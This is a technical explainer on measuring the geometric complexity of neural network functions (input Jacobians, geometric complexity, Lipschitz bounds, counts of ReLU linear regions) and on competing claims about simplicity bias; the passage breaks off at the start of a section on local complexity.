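# Geometric complexity of neural network functions during training, and what it says about simplicity bias

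## Neural networks as functions, and three claims called simplicity bias

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable coefficients. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. The function's output may change gently or sharply as the input changes, its shape may be nearly straight or full of bends, and it may swing up and down many times between two neighbouring data points. Researchers have measured these properties, loosely called the network's geometric complexity, before training, when the coefficients are random, while the network learns to fit its data, and afterwards.

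Much of the interest in geometric complexity comes from simplicity bias, the reported tendency of neural networks to represent or learn simple functions. This tendency is a popular explanation for why networks large enough to memorise their data still do well on new data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) calls it "well-documented". That is fair, but the evidence concerns at least three different claims.

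### Weights and the function they compute

An architecture is a formula f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of adjustable coefficients, called weights. Each choice of θ gives one particular function from inputs to outputs, the network function. Different weights can give the same function. For example, many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights leading into such a unit and halving those leading out does not change the network function. Simplicity bias is a claim about functions, so a fact about the weights has to be shown to hold for the function before it counts as evidence.

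A network that sorts inputs into classes produces one raw score per class, the logits, and a last step turns these into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct labels, averaged over the training examples. Training lowers it by gradient descent, which repeats the update

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the method *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD). Training starts from random weights, and the choice of how to draw them is the initialisation.

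Four architectures recur in this research. In a fully connected network (or multilayer perceptron), each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image. A residual network, or ResNet, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks trainable. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, mixes information between the elements of a sequence in proportions that depend on their content. Most of the experiments use small image collections such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

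### Why fitting the data settles so little

A network interpolates when it fits its training data with essentially zero error. It generalises when it also does well on new data, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on the training data and on new data. Modern networks are usually overparametrised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, and such networks interpolate easily.

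Suppose the data are ten points on a parabola. Infinitely many curves pass through all ten. One follows the parabola, and another shoots up to a thousand and back between each pair of points. Both have zero loss. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) trained a large fully connected network on this problem. The network's function started close to zero everywhere and grew gradually into the parabola, and its graph apparently stayed about as short as the fit allowed at each stage.

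The same freedom exists on real data. In their influential 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. It classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network still fitted every training image without taking much longer, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth of what their network had.

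### The complexity of a class and the complexity of one function

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by the poverty of the class of functions a method can choose from. The crudest measure of a class is its parameter count. A better one is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane it is three. Rademacher complexity asks how well the class can match coin flips on a given set of inputs:

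R = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where H is the class, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and E is the average over those random signs. For functions with outputs of ±1, a value near 1 means that some function in the class fits almost any random labelling.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theorem behind the approach. A class of functions has a finite VC dimension exactly when, given enough data, training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once. A smaller VC dimension gives a stronger guarantee.

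But these numbers describe the whole class of functions that an architecture can represent. The network that scored 85.75% and the one that scored 9.78% have the same architecture, so their parameter count, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are identical and can't distinguish them. And since the class fits random labels, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum and the resulting bound is vacuous, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out. Gradient descent reached the functions that fit random labels, so we can't save the bound by assuming that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still considers bounds that rest on architecture alone usually too weak, and turns instead to norms, compression, the geometry of the data or the bias of the algorithm.

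The capacity of a class of functions does not determine how complex its individual members are. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the sine curves sin(αx), a family that has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a large enough α makes the curve oscillate through almost any set of points. Conversely, a class containing only two functions has almost no capacity, however jagged both of them are. Describing a trained network therefore requires a measure that applies to a single function. One such measure is the *geometric complexity* of Dherin and colleagues, which averages the squared steepness of the logits over a dataset. Another is the number of linear regions, the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's function.

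### Three claims

If the function class does not explain which function a network learns, something about how the network reaches that function must. "Networks prefer simple functions" can mean any of the following.

1. Simplicity at initialisation: most random weight settings of an architecture compute simple functions.
2. Simple-first learning: training fits the simple parts of the target before the complex ones.
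3. Simple final solutions: among the functions that fit the data, training ends at a simple one.

The classic experiment on initialisation involves no training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. If all were equally likely, we would not expect a sample of any feasible size to contain the same function twice. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and found that some functions appeared repeatedly, with frequencies spanning as many orders of magnitude as the sample could resolve. All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that a standard compression scheme greatly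 shortens their tables of outputs.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that the bias holds for a wide range of initialisations but vanishes in a "chaotic" regime, outside normal practice, where all functions become equally likely. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) also notes that not every simple function is likely.

The best-known evidence for simple-first learning comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. They measured how much of a network's early performance could be explained by a linear classifier, which separates classes with a single flat boundary. On CIFAR-10 split into two classes, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance at the point where the network matched its accuracy. A random classifier of equal accuracy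 would have explained 31%. "Simple" has other meanings in this literature. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) lists learning low frequencies before high ones, and adds its own version, in which networks learn averages in the data before subtler statistics. The most general theory so far is that of Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their theory, a simple function needs few units (neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads), and training brings more units into use in stages, though a different initialisation can make the stages disappear.

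The evidence on final solutions is more divided. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which one coordinate predicted the label with a single cut and others predicted it only through seven alternating slabs. The trained networks relied only on the coordinate with the single cut, even when the starting weights were ten times larger or smaller. In contrast, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on the true ones, and reached zero training error but generalised badly.

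A toy model shows that each claim can hold without the other two. Take ten data points on a sloping straight line, and let the model be

f(x) = a + bx + Σ wⱼBⱼ(x),

a line plus many very narrow bumps Bⱼ, one on each data point and others in the gaps between them. The weights are a, b and the bump heights wⱼ. Count a straight line as simple and a row of spikes as complex.

Suppose all the weights start near zero and the bumps have a much higher learning rate than the line. The starting function is almost flat, so simplicity at initialisation holds. Training then fits the points with spikes and stops before the line has moved, so the network doesn't learn a simple function first or end up with one.

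If the bumps start at large random heights, the starting function is jagged. If the line also has the higher learning rate, training removes the straight-line part of the error first, as simple-first learning requires. But the bumps in the gaps between data points cover no data, so training never changes their heights, and the final function is jagged too.

The last case keeps the jagged start, makes the bumps fast again, and adds a weak penalty on them. Spikes fit the data first. The penalty then slowly shrinks every bump, the line takes over the fit, and training ends at the straight line. The final solution is simple, but this case has neither of the other two properties.

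Real networks show similar separations. Nakkiran and colleagues trained one on points in a disc with a wavy class boundary and 10% wrong labels. The learned boundary was almost straight at first, then followed the wave, and finally bent around the wrong labels. Any function that fits those labels has to be complicated, so this does not refute the third claim, but it does show that a simple function early in training is little evidence that the final one will be simple. In the other direction, *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a run that began from a network spoiled by random labels, with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Adding label noise during further training brought its test accuracy within one percentage point of the ordinary baseline.

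How much the starting weights matter seems to depend on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although training accuracy exceeded 99.5% in every setting. The spread was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and zero with a well-tuned standard SGD recipe. These results concern accuracy rather than simplicity, but they suggest that the final function is hard to predict from the initial one.

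### Simplicity as an explanation of generalisation

Even if all three claims were true, it would not follow that networks generalise *because* they prefer simple functions. In the toy model, the straight line is wrong if the real relationship has a sharp spike in one of the gaps. The explanation also requires real-world targets to be simple or structured, which Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume. Their network generalised poorly when the target was complex.

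Sterkenburg and colleagues press this point hardest. Classical theory has a theorem linking the simplicity of a class to generalisation, but they know of nothing comparable for the simplicity of an individual function. How short a function's description is also depends on the language used to describe it. The nearest candidates are bounds for networks that compress well, but these are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a scheme fixed in advance, which is again an assumption about the data. That assumption may well be true of photographs and text, but then the match between network and data explains why the network generalises. *Position* (2026) raises the more deflationary possibility that networks are biased only towards frequent patterns, and that these patterns are simple because of nature or the way people collect data.

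Theorists treat the matter as unsettled. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026) lists ten open directions for the field. The third is whether deep learning implicitly minimises some notion of functional complexity and, if so, which one. Candidates include Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes the function), circuit size and the norm of the weights. According to the paper, researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in highly specific settings. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, whereas a few lines of code can compute the steepness of a network function at a data point.

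## Measuring how steeply a network's output changes

A curve on graph paper has one slope at each point. A network that takes in a photograph and returns ten scores has a separate slope for every pairing of a pixel value with a score, and the table of these slopes is the input Jacobian. For a network f with d inputs and k outputs, the input Jacobian at the point x is the k × d matrix J(x) with entries

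J(x)ᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ,

the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. Adding a small change δ to the input changes the output by about J(x)δ. For a CIFAR-10 classifier the matrix has 10 × 3,072 entries, or about 31,000 for each image.

Two common norms reduce the matrix to a single number. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, so it measures the network's response in its most sensitive direction. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it accounts for the response in every direction. For a small step in a random direction, the squared change in output divided by the squared step length is ‖J‖_F²/d on average.

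### Geometric complexity

Geometric complexity (GC), as Dherin and colleagues define it, is the mean of the squared Frobenius norm over a dataset D:

GC(f, D) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖J(x)‖_F², with the sum running over every x in D.

Here f returns the logits, not the probabilities. This matters because when a network is confident enough to give one class a probability of 0.9999, even a sizeable change in the logits barely changes that probability, so a steep function can look flat if measured by its probabilities.

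GC depends only on the function and the data, unlike the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can change that sum without changing the function.

For a linear map f(x) = Ax + b, the two quantities are equal. The Jacobian is A at every point, so GC is ‖A‖_F², the sum of the squared entries of A, regardless of the data. A constant function has a GC of zero.

A ReLU network is linear in pieces. Near a given input each unit is either on or off, and the whole network reduces to

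f(x) = W_L P_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ P₁ W₁ x + c,

where the W's are the weight matrices of the L layers, c is a constant, and each P is a diagonal matrix with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off. The Jacobian is the product of the matrices in front of x. It stays the same until the input crosses into a region where a different set of units is on. If nᵢ data points fall in region i, where the function is Aᵢx + bᵢ, then

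GC = Σᵢ (nᵢ/|D|) ‖Aᵢ‖_F².

So GC is an average over linear regions, weighted by how many data points each one contains. A region without data doesn't affect GC, however steep the function is there. A random batch has roughly the same GC as the full dataset if its points are distributed across the regions in roughly the same proportions. The Jacobian doesn't exist on the boundaries between regions, but these have zero volume, so data from a continuous distribution almost never land on them.

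*On residual network depth* (2025) applies this definition of geometric complexity (GC) to residual networks. It derives that, to first order, a network's GC equals its GC without the residual blocks plus a term proportional to the factor that scales those blocks.

### Arc length, volume and energy

The square in the definition has a geometric meaning. The graph of a function of one variable between x = a and x = b has the arc length

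∫ √(1 + f′(x)²) dx.

When z is small, √(1 + z) is close to 1 + z/2. For a function with small slopes the arc length is therefore about

(b − a) + ½ ∫ f′(x)² dx.

The first term is the length of a flat line. The second is the Dirichlet energy, which physicists and geometers use to measure how much a function varies. Harmonic functions minimise this energy for given values on the boundary. One example is the steady temperature across a metal plate whose edges stay at fixed temperatures.

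Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, carried this over to many inputs. The graph of a function with d inputs and one output is a d-dimensional surface, and its volume is

∫ √(1 + ‖∇f‖²) dx ≈ (volume of the domain) + ½ ∫ ‖∇f‖² dx.

They then replaced the integral with an average over the data points. Their version keeps the factor of ½, which the later definition of GC omits. With several outputs, the exact integrand becomes √det(I + JᵀJ), where I is the identity matrix. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, 2026) also uses √(1 + ‖J‖_F²) for several outputs, although this is exact only for one. Both expressions are close to 1 + ½‖J‖_F² when slopes are small, so the link between volume and energy still holds.

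It does not hold for steep slopes. For example, suppose four functions all run from (0,0) to (1,1), with data spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, so that geometric complexity (GC) is the mean squared slope. Total variation is the total distance the output moves up and down.

| Function | Mean squared slope | Arc length | Total variation | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1 |
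| Flat to x = 0.5, then slope 2 | 2 | 1.618 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat to x = 0.99, then slope 100 | 100 | 1.990 | 1 | 100 |
| Up, down and up again, each with slope ±3 | 9 | 3.162 | 3 | 3 |

The bent function in the second row is flat over half the interval and has a squared slope of 4 over the other half, so its mean squared slope is 2. Its graph has a flat piece of length 0.5 and a sloping piece of length ½√5, or about 1.118. The small-slope formula gives 1.5 for the straight line, which is 6% too high, and 2 for the bent function, which is 24% too high. For the sharp step in the third row, it gives 51, but the true length is just under 2.

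The measures also rank functions differently. The sharp step is eleven times as complex as the zigzag by mean squared slope, but the zigzag is more complex by arc length and total variation. GC is most sensitive to abrupt change, and total variation to repeated swings. Dherin and colleagues remark that minimising arc length is equivalent to minimising Dirichlet energy. This holds for gentle curves, such as their network fitted to ten points on a parabola, but it isn't a general rule for ranking functions.

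### Total variation along paths

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use total variation to measure trained networks. They pick two training examples at random, move in equal steps x₀, x₁, …, xₙ along the straight line from one to the other, and add up the absolute changes in the output:

|f(x₁) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + … + |f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)|.

The average over many such pairs is the network's total variation along paths. If the network has several outputs, Teney and colleagues examine one at a time, chosen at random. The method needs no derivatives, and they found it easier to implement reliably than an analysis of the function's frequencies. The results of the two methods correlate closely.

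Most of each path lies between data points, where GC is not measured. But the point halfway between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck looks like a double exposure, so some of the variation along the path may come from inputs that no user would give the network. Also, as the first three rows of the table show, a path on which the output only rises has the same total variation whether the rise is gradual or sudden.

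### The Lipschitz constant and its bounds

GC and total variation are averages. The Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. It is the smallest number C for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ C ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of points x and y in a domain. For a differentiable function on a domain without holes or dents, it equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere. In the table above it is the largest slope.

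The Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on GC. The squared Frobenius norm of a k × d matrix is the sum of the squares of at most min(k,d) stretching factors, known as singular values, and none of them exceeds the spectral norm. Hence

GC ≤ min(k,d) · C².

*A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) omits the factor min(k,d) from the upper bound on GC. This is correct only when there is a single input or output. For example, the map that returns its two inputs unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a GC of 2. The paper also gives an example in which GC is far below the upper bound. The function f(x) is 0 when x is below 0, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. If all the data lie on the flat parts, GC is zero, though the Lipschitz constant is 1.

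Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore trap it between two numbers that they can compute. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training point. The upper bound is the product of the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a plain ReLU network this gives

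max over x in the data of ‖J(x)‖₂ ≤ C ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂.

The right-hand side follows from the chain rule. The Jacobian of the whole network is a product of the layers' Jacobians, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. ReLU units have slope 0 or 1, so they never increase the product. The two sides are equal only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, and all the units along the way are on. Real networks fall short of this at every layer, and the shortfalls multiply. Overestimating each of 50 layers by a factor of six inflates the product by about 10³⁹.

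Khromov and Singh trained ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 200,000 of the photographs to compute a lower bound on the maximum steepness of the network's output. The upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. Even before training, the upper bound was around 10²⁷.

The true value is probably much nearer the lower bound. Khromov and Singh trained a small test network on 45 points in a square and got a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1. The largest slope they found among a million points covering the square was 144.2. The slope was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lay close to those boundaries. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them in pairs. The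 norms at the blends were higher, but less than twice as high.

A million points cover almost none of a space with 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in one of these photographs, so the ImageNet experiment doesn't rule out much steeper places far from the data. It does support Khromov and Singh's narrower claim that the lower bound is a fair guide to the steepest behaviour near the data, while the product of layer norms is no guide to it.

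*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes two methods that give better upper bounds than multiplying norms but take far more computation. LipMIP is exact for ReLU networks on bounded domains, and LipSDP gives strong guarantees. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) covers several recent attempts to make LipSDP faster, including one whose memory use doesn't grow with depth. The product bound is still popular because it takes so little computation, and *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) links its looseness to networks whose weights are unconstrained.

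Transformers are even harder to bound because their standard attention layers, which mix information between tokens (word fragments), have no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) altered the architecture and constrained the weights so that a bound existed. A transformer with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the tokens in a sample of internet text, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. When they loosened the constraints enough to match the baseline, the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Yet the largest number anywhere inside that network on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 in the baseline, so the bound is almost no guide to how the network behaves on text.

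### A mean Jacobian norm is not GC

Khromov and Singh also track the mean of ‖J(x)‖₂ over the training data. This quantity differs from GC, which averages the squared Frobenius norm, although they call it "equivalent" to GC.

Averaging squared slopes can distinguish functions that have the same mean slope. The straight line and the bent function in the table both have a mean slope of 1, but their mean squared slopes are 1 and 2. The choice of norm also matters, since a map that returns its ten inputs unchanged has a mean spectral norm of 1 but a GC of 10. If training doubles every slope, the mean norm doubles while GC quadruples, so growth factors from the two measures are not comparable.

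### What the Jacobians cost

An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs and 150,528 inputs, so a single Jacobian has about 150 million entries. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the Jacobians for all 1.2 million training photographs at one moment in training takes almost as much computation as an entire training run. Repeating this throughout training would be infeasible, so they used samples.

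The error from using only a sample of the training set depends on the measure. The lower Lipschitz bound is a maximum over the training photographs, so a sample can easily miss the one that sets it. For ResNet18, the bound from random subsets of 50,000 photographs was on average 21% below the value for the full training set, and the bound from subsets of 200,000 was 11% below.

GC is easier to estimate because it is an average. *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo, 2024) tests three shortcuts on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes: using fewer images, a random selection of the Jacobian's entries, or a random selection of the outputs. Over 20 trials of each, the estimates stayed close to the full value. This is a large practical advantage over the Lipschitz constant, because GC has an exact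 value on a given dataset and can be estimated closely with little computation.

### Spikes between the data points

An exact value for GC can still be misleading, because it describes the function only at the data points. Suppose the data lie at x = 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, and add to any fitted function the wave

H · sin²(πnx).

The wave and its slope are both zero at every data point. Adding it leaves the training loss and GC unchanged, but the new function rises by H and falls back between each pair of neighbouring points, where H can be a thousand or a million. Total variation along paths would detect the wave if the steps were fine enough. The lower Lipschitz bound would not detect it, because it uses the same points as GC.

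Measuring the energy over the whole domain doesn't solve this problem, because in many dimensions a tall spike can occupy almost no volume. For example, a pyramid of height 1 on a cube that extends a distance r from a data point in each of N directions has slope 1/r throughout the cube. The cube's volume is (2r)ᴺ, so the integral of the squared slope is (2r)ᴺ/r². With r = 0.1 and N = 100, this is about 10⁻⁶⁸. A function that is zero everywhere except for a spike at each data point can therefore fit the data perfectly with almost no energy. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos show that the models they study, which are sums of products of one-variable curves, can do this. They found that penalising the total energy was ineffective as a result, so they penalise the energy inside small cubes around the training points instead. Changing the size of the cubes can take this measure from close to GC to close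 to the total energy.

Statistics offers some protection against an unlucky sample. If the Lipschitz constant is C, then ‖J(x)‖_F² always lies between 0 and min(k,d)·C². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, then implies that with probability at least 1 − δ/2

(GC over the whole data distribution) ≤ (GC on m random points) + min(k,d) · C² · √(log(2/δ) / 2m).

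Munn and colleagues state this result with C in place of min(k,d)·C². That can't hold in general, because multiplying the outputs by ten multiplies GC by a hundred but C only by ten. Both versions of the guarantee contain the Lipschitz constant, and using the product bound for that constant in a deep network makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The guarantee also assumes that the function was chosen without using the m points, whereas Dherin and colleagues compute GC on the training set.

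### Changing the scale of the logits

The other weakness is that these measures depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive number c doesn't change which one is highest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. But it multiplies every entry of the Jacobian by c, and GC by c². With c = 10, GC rises a hundredfold, and the Lipschitz constant and total variation along paths rise tenfold, although no boundary between classes has moved.

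Regression targets fix the scale of the network's output, but classification labels don't. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the usual cross-entropy loss further just by enlarging its logits, which raises the probability it gives the correct class. A rise in GC late in training may therefore reflect only growing confidence.

The standard remedy is to divide by the margin, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the highest other logit. Rescaling also multiplies the margin by c, so the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the margin doesn't change. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) bases its complexity measure on this ratio, using the product of layer norms, and Munn and colleagues later normalised GC by the margin. GC grows with the square of c, so the matching ratio divides it by the squared margin.

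GC also depends on the scale of the inputs. Some programs store pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. If two networks give identical outputs for the same pictures but use these different pixel ranges, their GC differs by a factor of 255², or 65,025. Their total variation along paths is the same, because it sums changes in the output, which don't depend on the input's units. GC values from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same image preprocessing.

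## Measuring how often the function bends

Scaling up a network's logits raises its geometric complexity but doesn't change where the function bends, so how often a function bends is a separate question from how steep it is. The question has a precise answer for ReLU networks, because they are linear except where a unit switches on or off.

### How ReLU units cut up input space

A unit in the first hidden layer, with weights w and bias b, outputs max(0, w·x + b). The inputs for which w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, which is a point if x has one dimension, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. The unit outputs zero on one side of the hyperplane, and its output rises linearly on the other.

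Every further unit in the layer adds another hyperplane. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a classical result in geometry: n hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions into at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Hyperplanes in random positions almost always reach this maximum. Three lines cut a plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and 20 lines cut it into 211.

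Second-layer units receive the outputs of the first layer. Inside any one first-layer region, those outputs are linear in x, so a second-layer unit again switches along a flat boundary. The outputs follow a different linear rule in the neighbouring region, so this boundary is a hyperplane that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. Each later layer divides the existing regions in the same way. Every region has its own pattern of units that are on and off, so a network with N hidden units can have at most 2ᴺ regions.

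### The largest possible number of regions

Depth can make the number of regions enormous. Take one input between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units that together compute

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

The graph of g is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the output into an identical layer gives g(g(x)), which has two tents because g(x) covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce 512 tents made up of 1,024 straight pieces in all. A single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces.

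Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding. The layer lays one half of the interval on top of the other, like a strip of paper, and a cut through folded paper shows up several times when the paper is unfolded. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, none narrower than n₀, they prove that the largest possible number of regions is at least

( ⌊n₁/n₀⌋ · ⌊n₂/n₀⌋ ⋯ ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋ )^n₀ · [ C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,n₀) ],

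where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and five layers of 20 units, each of the first four layers multiplies the number by 10² and the last contributes 211, which makes about 21 billion regions. One layer with the same 100 units reaches at most 5,051.

### The typical number of regions

These are the best results that carefully chosen weights can achieve, whereas a network whose weights are all zero has a single region. For random weights, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of regions along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units. Depth makes little difference unless the layers are very narrow.

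A new unit adds a bend only where its input crosses its switching threshold. Under a standard initialisation, that input has a moderate slope, so it can't repeatedly cross a wide range over a short stretch. A random bias puts the threshold somewhere in the range, and the input crosses it only a few times. Each unit therefore adds a few bends, whereas the tents multiply the number of existing bends.

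This works only because each layer of tents lines up exactly with the one before. If noise lowers a tent's peak from 1 to below ½, its output never reaches the next layer's bend at ½, so that layer adds no folds. Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar network, and most of its structure collapsed. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly argued that highly complex functions are not isolated cases, since a small enough change to the weights never removes a region. For a deep stack of tents, however, the change must be very small, so random weights have almost no chance of being close enough to the required values.

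Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, along lines through the origin and a training image. These lines crossed almost exactly one region per unit at the start, and the number stayed within a small factor of this throughout training. On a plane through three images, a network with 192 hidden units had roughly 192² (37,000) regions.

Counting regions over the whole input space would be much less informative. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, gives a later result by Hanin and Rolnick for the average number of regions in a network with N units and n₀ inputs. If there are more units than inputs, the average is at most of order (TN)^n₀/n₀!, where T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. Otherwise the bound is 2ᴺ, the absolute maximum. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and by the formula for hyperplanes, a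 single layer of 192 random units almost always cuts that space into all 2¹⁹² possible regions, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Nearly every choice of weights gives the same count, so it can't separate simple functions from complex ones.

### An exact formula for random networks

Theorists have recently worked out the constants for networks with one input and one output. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, proved that each unit in a very wide random network adds an average of one bend over the whole input line. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, gave an exact formula for the average number of bends in networks of finite width, over any interval.

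They assume independent Gaussian weights and biases with mean zero. Hold the earlier layers fixed, and let z(t) be the input to one unit when the network's input is t. Both z(t) and its slope z′(t) are then Gaussian. Call their variances S and Q and their covariance C, all of which may vary with t. The average number of times the unit switches in an interval I is exactly

(1/π) ∫ √( Q/S − (C/S)² ) dt, with the integral running over I.

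Between the bends of the earlier layers, z is a straight line. By the Kac–Rice formula, the chance that it crosses zero near t is the probability density of z(t) at zero times the average absolute slope when z(t) = 0. For Gaussian variables, these two factors are 1/√(2πS) and √(2/π)·√(Q − C²/S), and their product is 1/π times the square root above.

Adding up the units and averaging over the earlier layers gives the expected number of bends between t = p and t = q:

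Σ over layers ℓ of (n_ℓ/π) · [ arctan(q√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ)) − arctan(p√(B_ℓ/A_ℓ)) ].

This is exact for one hidden layer. For deeper networks it has an error that becomes negligible, relative to the number of units, as the layers get wider. If β is the variance of the biases and γ that of the weights (before the usual division by layer width), then A₁ = β and B₁ = γ, and each later layer has

A_ℓ = β + γA_(ℓ−1)/2 and B_ℓ = γB_(ℓ−1)/2.

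For β = γ = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, each unit adds an average of 1/2 of a bend in the first layer, 1/3 in the second and 0.23 in the third. A network with three layers of 64 units should therefore average 69.06 straight pieces on this interval, and Özkan and Hirsch found an average of 68.72 in simulations. With folding, the same units could produce at least 266,240 pieces.

How the units are divided between layers also matters a little. With 128 units in the first layer and 64 in the second, the formula gives 86.33 pieces, and the simulated average was 86.17. Swapping the two widths gives 75.67, against 74.71 in simulation. Over the whole line this difference disappears, because each bracket becomes π and every unit contributes one bend, as in the result of Kogan and colleagues.

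The formula counts switches inside the network, but a switch does not bend the output if every unit in some later layer is off. In a random layer of n units, this has a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ. Özkan and Hirsch compared the number of switches with the number of bends in networks that classify breast tumours from 30 measurements of their cell nuclei. The two numbers were equal in all but six of 159,100 comparisons along line segments, some made before training and some after.

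### Two definitions of local complexity

Local complexity (LC) is the density of region boundaries near real data, where users care about a classifier's behaviour. Researchers have defined it in two ways.

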